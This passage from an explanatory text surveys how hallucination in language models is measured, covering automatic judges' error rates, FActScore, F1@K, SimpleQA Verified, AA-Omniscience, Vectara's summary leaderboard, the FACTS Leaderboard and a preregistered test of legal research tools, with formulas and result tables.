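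Better automatic judges still make mistakes. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's judge with human annotators on answers to questions about images. The judge caught 78% of the contradictions that the annotators found. When it reported a contradiction, the annotators agreed 63% of the time.

Such mistakes distort hallucination rates most when hallucinations are rare. Let $h$ be the true share of hallucinated outputs, $r$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

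$$m = hr + (1-h)f.$$

Suppose a detector flags 80% of outputs that contain a hallucination ($r$) and 5% of those that don't ($f$), which would be far better than any detector's performance on FaithBench. If a model hallucinates in 2% of its outputs, the measured rate is 6.5%, and three-quarters of the flagged outputs contain no hallucination. If the true rate is 10%, the measured rate is 12.5%.

The formula can be rewritten as $m = f + h(r-f)$, so if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every model and $r$ is larger than $f$, $m$ still ranks the models correctly. This may be why Vectara's automatic leaderboard ranked the ten models in FaithBench in roughly the same order as the human labels. The ranking becomes unreliable if a judge is more lenient with some models' writing than with others'.

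### Asking whether a claim can be verified and refuted

A judge that must answer "true" or "false" will misclassify some claims because it lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) instead ask a model separately whether it can verify the claim and whether it can refute it. They ask each question several times and take the majority answer.

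The test used 400 questions from SimpleQA, each paired with a right or wrong answer. The table gives average results for the three larger judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Verified? | Refuted? | What the result indicates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The judge's answers favor the claim | 22.8% |
| No | Yes | The judge's answers oppose the claim | 35.7% |
| Yes | Yes | The judge's answers conflict | 31.0% |
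| No | No | The judge can't settle the claim | 10.6% |

One example is the claim that America was discovered in 1492. The judge neither verified nor refuted it, because views differ on who discovered America.

The test set was balanced between right and wrong answers, so counting every claim outside the top row as false would label far too many claims false (77%). Most of the excess would come from the judge's lack of knowledge and its contradictions.

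On the 58% of claims where the judges gave a clear verdict, they had an F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.66 for the same models when they had to call every claim true or false. (F1 combines how many of the claims of a given kind a judge finds with how often it is right when it reports one. Here it is averaged over true and false claims.) This comparison favors the new method, since the claims it left undecided were probably harder. The new method also takes about twice as much computation.

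Allen and colleagues want to use the pairs of answers in a paraconsistent logic, which tolerates contradictions. Van Deemter thought a broad definition of hallucination would need this kind of logic.

We can also ask whether a document verifies a claim and whether it refutes it. The leaflet refutes the traffic figure but neither verifies nor refutes the length. In older terms, the traffic figure is an intrinsic hallucination and the length is an extrinsic one. If one encyclopedia confirms the opening date and another contradicts it, the two together both verify and refute it.

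### Precision in long answers

For long answers, the best-known measure is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on biographies. If $A(y)$ is the set of claims in an answer $y$, and $K$ is a knowledge source such as Wikipedia, the score is the share of claims that $K$ supports:

$$\text{FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A(y)|}\sum_{a \in A(y)} \mathbf 1[K \text{ supports } a].$$

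A model's overall score is the average over the prompts it answers, so the prompts it declines do not lower the score. With the encyclopedia as $K$, the description of the bridge scores 80%, although only 60% of its claims are true. FActScore is still in use, and *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* uses it to label hallucinations in one of its datasets.

Later measures changed what counts. VeriScore, from 2024, extracts only claims that someone could verify, which leaves out things like advice and opinions. In the same year, Wei and colleagues at Google proposed F1@K, which checks claims with web searches and also rewards answers for containing enough information. If an answer has $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones, and a reader wants about $K$ supported claims (here a number, not a source), then

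$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

An answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 has the same precision as one with 40 out of 50. With $K = 40$, the short answer scores 0.18 and the long one 0.89. But the long answer has ten unsupported claims and the short answer has only one, so a reader who wants to avoid being misled might still prefer the short answer.

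### Short factual questions

Short questions don't need splitting because each asks for a single fact. In SimpleQA Verified, a model judge marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged wrong answer counts as incorrect if it commits to one candidate, and as not attempted if it lists several without choosing. The judge ignores extra information that doesn't contradict the official answer, so a response marked correct can still contain a falsehood.

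The score, again called F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $a$ abstentions, this simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + a}.$$

An error adds twice as much to the denominator as an abstention, but guessing still often raises the score. One more attempt adds, on average, twice its chance of being right to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever that chance is more than half the current score. A model with a score of 0.5 can therefore raise it by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 25%.

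The table shows results from September 2025. The last column subtracts the incorrect share from the correct share.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F1 | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2 | −41.3 |

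Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F1 score, but Flash gave more than four times as many false answers. All these figures are for models answering from memory. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores when models can use tools such as web search.

### Scores that penalize wrong answers

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses "correct minus incorrect" as its main score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative publications. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident, and another model grades the answers. With $p$ partially correct answers and the other letters as before, the score is

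$$\text{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

An error subtracts as many points as a correct answer adds, which is Kalai and colleagues' penalty for $t = 0.5$. A model that always abstains scores 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the first results.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", but its denominator leaves out every correct answer:

$$H = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

This hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so it can differ greatly from how often a user gets a wrong answer. A model that gets 90 questions right, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 2 has a hallucination rate of 80%. A model that gets 10 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 70 has a rate of about 22%, although it gives more than twice as many wrong answers.

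Artificial Analysis released the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, both at its maximum effort setting. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answers incorrectly, about 12%. Its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it doesn't get right.

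A model with a low hallucination rate seldom answers wrongly when it lacks the answer, but it may not know much. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has the lowest, at 4%, so it answers at most 4% of the questions wrongly. But versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest overall scores, and the third is 64. Carbon scores no higher than that, so it can answer at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. A user might prefer Fable if they can check the answers and Carbon if they can't.

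Scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard have risen quickly. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. In a 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. Version 1.1 then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise to 67 probably understates the improvement.

### Support by a supplied document

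Other leaderboards give the model a document and test whether it stays within it. Vectara asks each model to summarize a private collection of articles. Its detector, HHEM, then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. If $s(d_i, y_i)$ is the score for summary $y_i$ of article $d_i$, the hallucination rate for $n$ articles is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\,[\,s(d_i,y_i) < 0.5\,].$$

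The formula doesn't depend on whether the article is true. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), a secondary source, lists rates from a May 2026 snapshot: 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. Given how often detectors make mistakes, gaps this small are weak evidence of a real difference between models. Since 2025, Vectara has also run a leaderboard based on FaithJudge, a model that judges outputs using human-labeled examples of hallucinations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) presents it as a more reliable way to compare models.

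A model answering from a supplied document could get a perfect score for support by copying out one sentence of it. To prevent this, the original version of FACTS Grounding, Google's test of long answers of this kind, passed a response only if it adequately addressed the user's request and the document supported everything in it that needed support. The second version, part of the FACTS Leaderboard, has improved judges.

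### The same models in a different order

The FACTS Leaderboard also includes Parametric, a test of 2,104 questions for models to answer from memory. Wikipedia contains all the answers. The table compares some of the 15 models on both tests, as of December 2025.

| Model | Grounding (support) | Rank | Parametric (factuality) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 1 | 63.2% | 2 |
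| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 2 | 30.7% | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 4 | 76.4% | 1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 5 | 30.6% | 10 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 10 | 58.6% | 3 |
| o3 | 36.2% | 14 | 57.1% | 4 |

The rank correlation between the two tests across all 15 models is only about 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Cheng and colleagues average these tests with two others, one on images and one on web search, to get an overall score. Claude 4.5 Opus and o3 get almost the same overall score, 51.3 and 52.0, although Claude is much better at staying within a document and o3 is much better at answering from memory.

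Some of the difference comes from abstention. Parametric accuracy counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which lowers cautious models' scores. Claude 4.1 Opus came eighth on Parametric with 33.2%, but it led the first AA-Omniscience results, where caution helped. Two factuality tests can therefore rank different models first, and a low score on one doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives many false answers.

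### Legal research tools that promised no hallucinations

The difference between support and truth mattered commercially in the legal industry. By 2024, several companies were selling research tools that search a legal database and pass the results to a language model. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext claimed that its product "does not make up facts". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, which they describe as the first preregistered evaluation of these tools, meaning they published their questions and plan in advance.

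They scored correctness and support separately because a tool can fail at either. It might retrieve irrelevant cases, answer correctly from the model's memory, and then cite one of those cases as if it supported the answer. A lawyer who repeated the citation in court would be in trouble even though the legal claim was true. The table shows how they would classify some answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

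| Answer | Classification | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | No |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Yes |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | No, but incomplete |
| There is no such right | Incorrect | Yes |
| A refusal | Refusal | No, but incomplete |

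A response is a hallucination if it contains a false statement or wrongly presents a source as supporting a claim. An accurate answer without a citation is merely incomplete, because it doesn't misrepresent a source. "Grounded" has a stricter meaning here than in computer science, because the cited source must be legally applicable. A faithful summary of an overruled case therefore doesn't qualify.

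The test had 202 questions. Eighty were about general legal research, including questions from bar exam preparation, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or time, such as questions about overturned cases. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers entered the questions by hand between March and May 2024 and graded the answers themselves. On a sample of 48 responses, a grader who hadn't seen the earlier labels agreed with them 85.4% of the time.

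| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without a database. Lexis and Practical Law had about the same hallucination rate, but Practical Law often gave no complete answer. Among complete answers, about a fifth of Lexis's were hallucinations, compared with over 40% for each of the other two. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis and 175 for Practical Law, which left more room for false claims.

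The researchers traced the errors to several causes, which often overlapped. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis's hallucinations, and faulty reasoning about the retrieved text contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool, for example, stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. Sources that didn't apply, because they came from the wrong court or were no longer good law, contributed to 23–38% of each tool's hallucinations.

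The difference between support and truth is clearest when a source does not apply. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard and linked to a real case that described it. The case had not been overturned, but the Supreme Court had abandoned the standard in 2022, so the answer was wrong even though the linked case supported it. As with Air Canada's refund policy, legal facts depend largely on documents, but someone still has to work out which document has authority now.

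The companies used "hallucination" more narrowly, which made their promises easier to keep. One executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, seemed to mean only the invention of cases, statutes or regulations. Another defined hallucinations as responses that "sound plausible but are completely false", which leaves out answers that are only partly false. LexisNexis's promise was that its links would lead to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case that a different judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

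These rates are for products from the spring of 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. The company said it promised only that linked citations would be free of hallucination, not that the product would be perfect. The questions were also deliberately difficult, so the rates don't show how often lawyers encountered hallucinations in ordinary work.

Later tests of legal AI have models produce whole documents instead of answering questions. Artificial Analysis runs one with the legal AI company Harvey, using 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. Three model judges grade each response against a list of criteria and check it against the documents supplied with the task. A response that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. This rule heavily penalizes claims that the supplied documents don't support, but it won't catch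 a mistake copied from those documents unless one of the criteria covers it.
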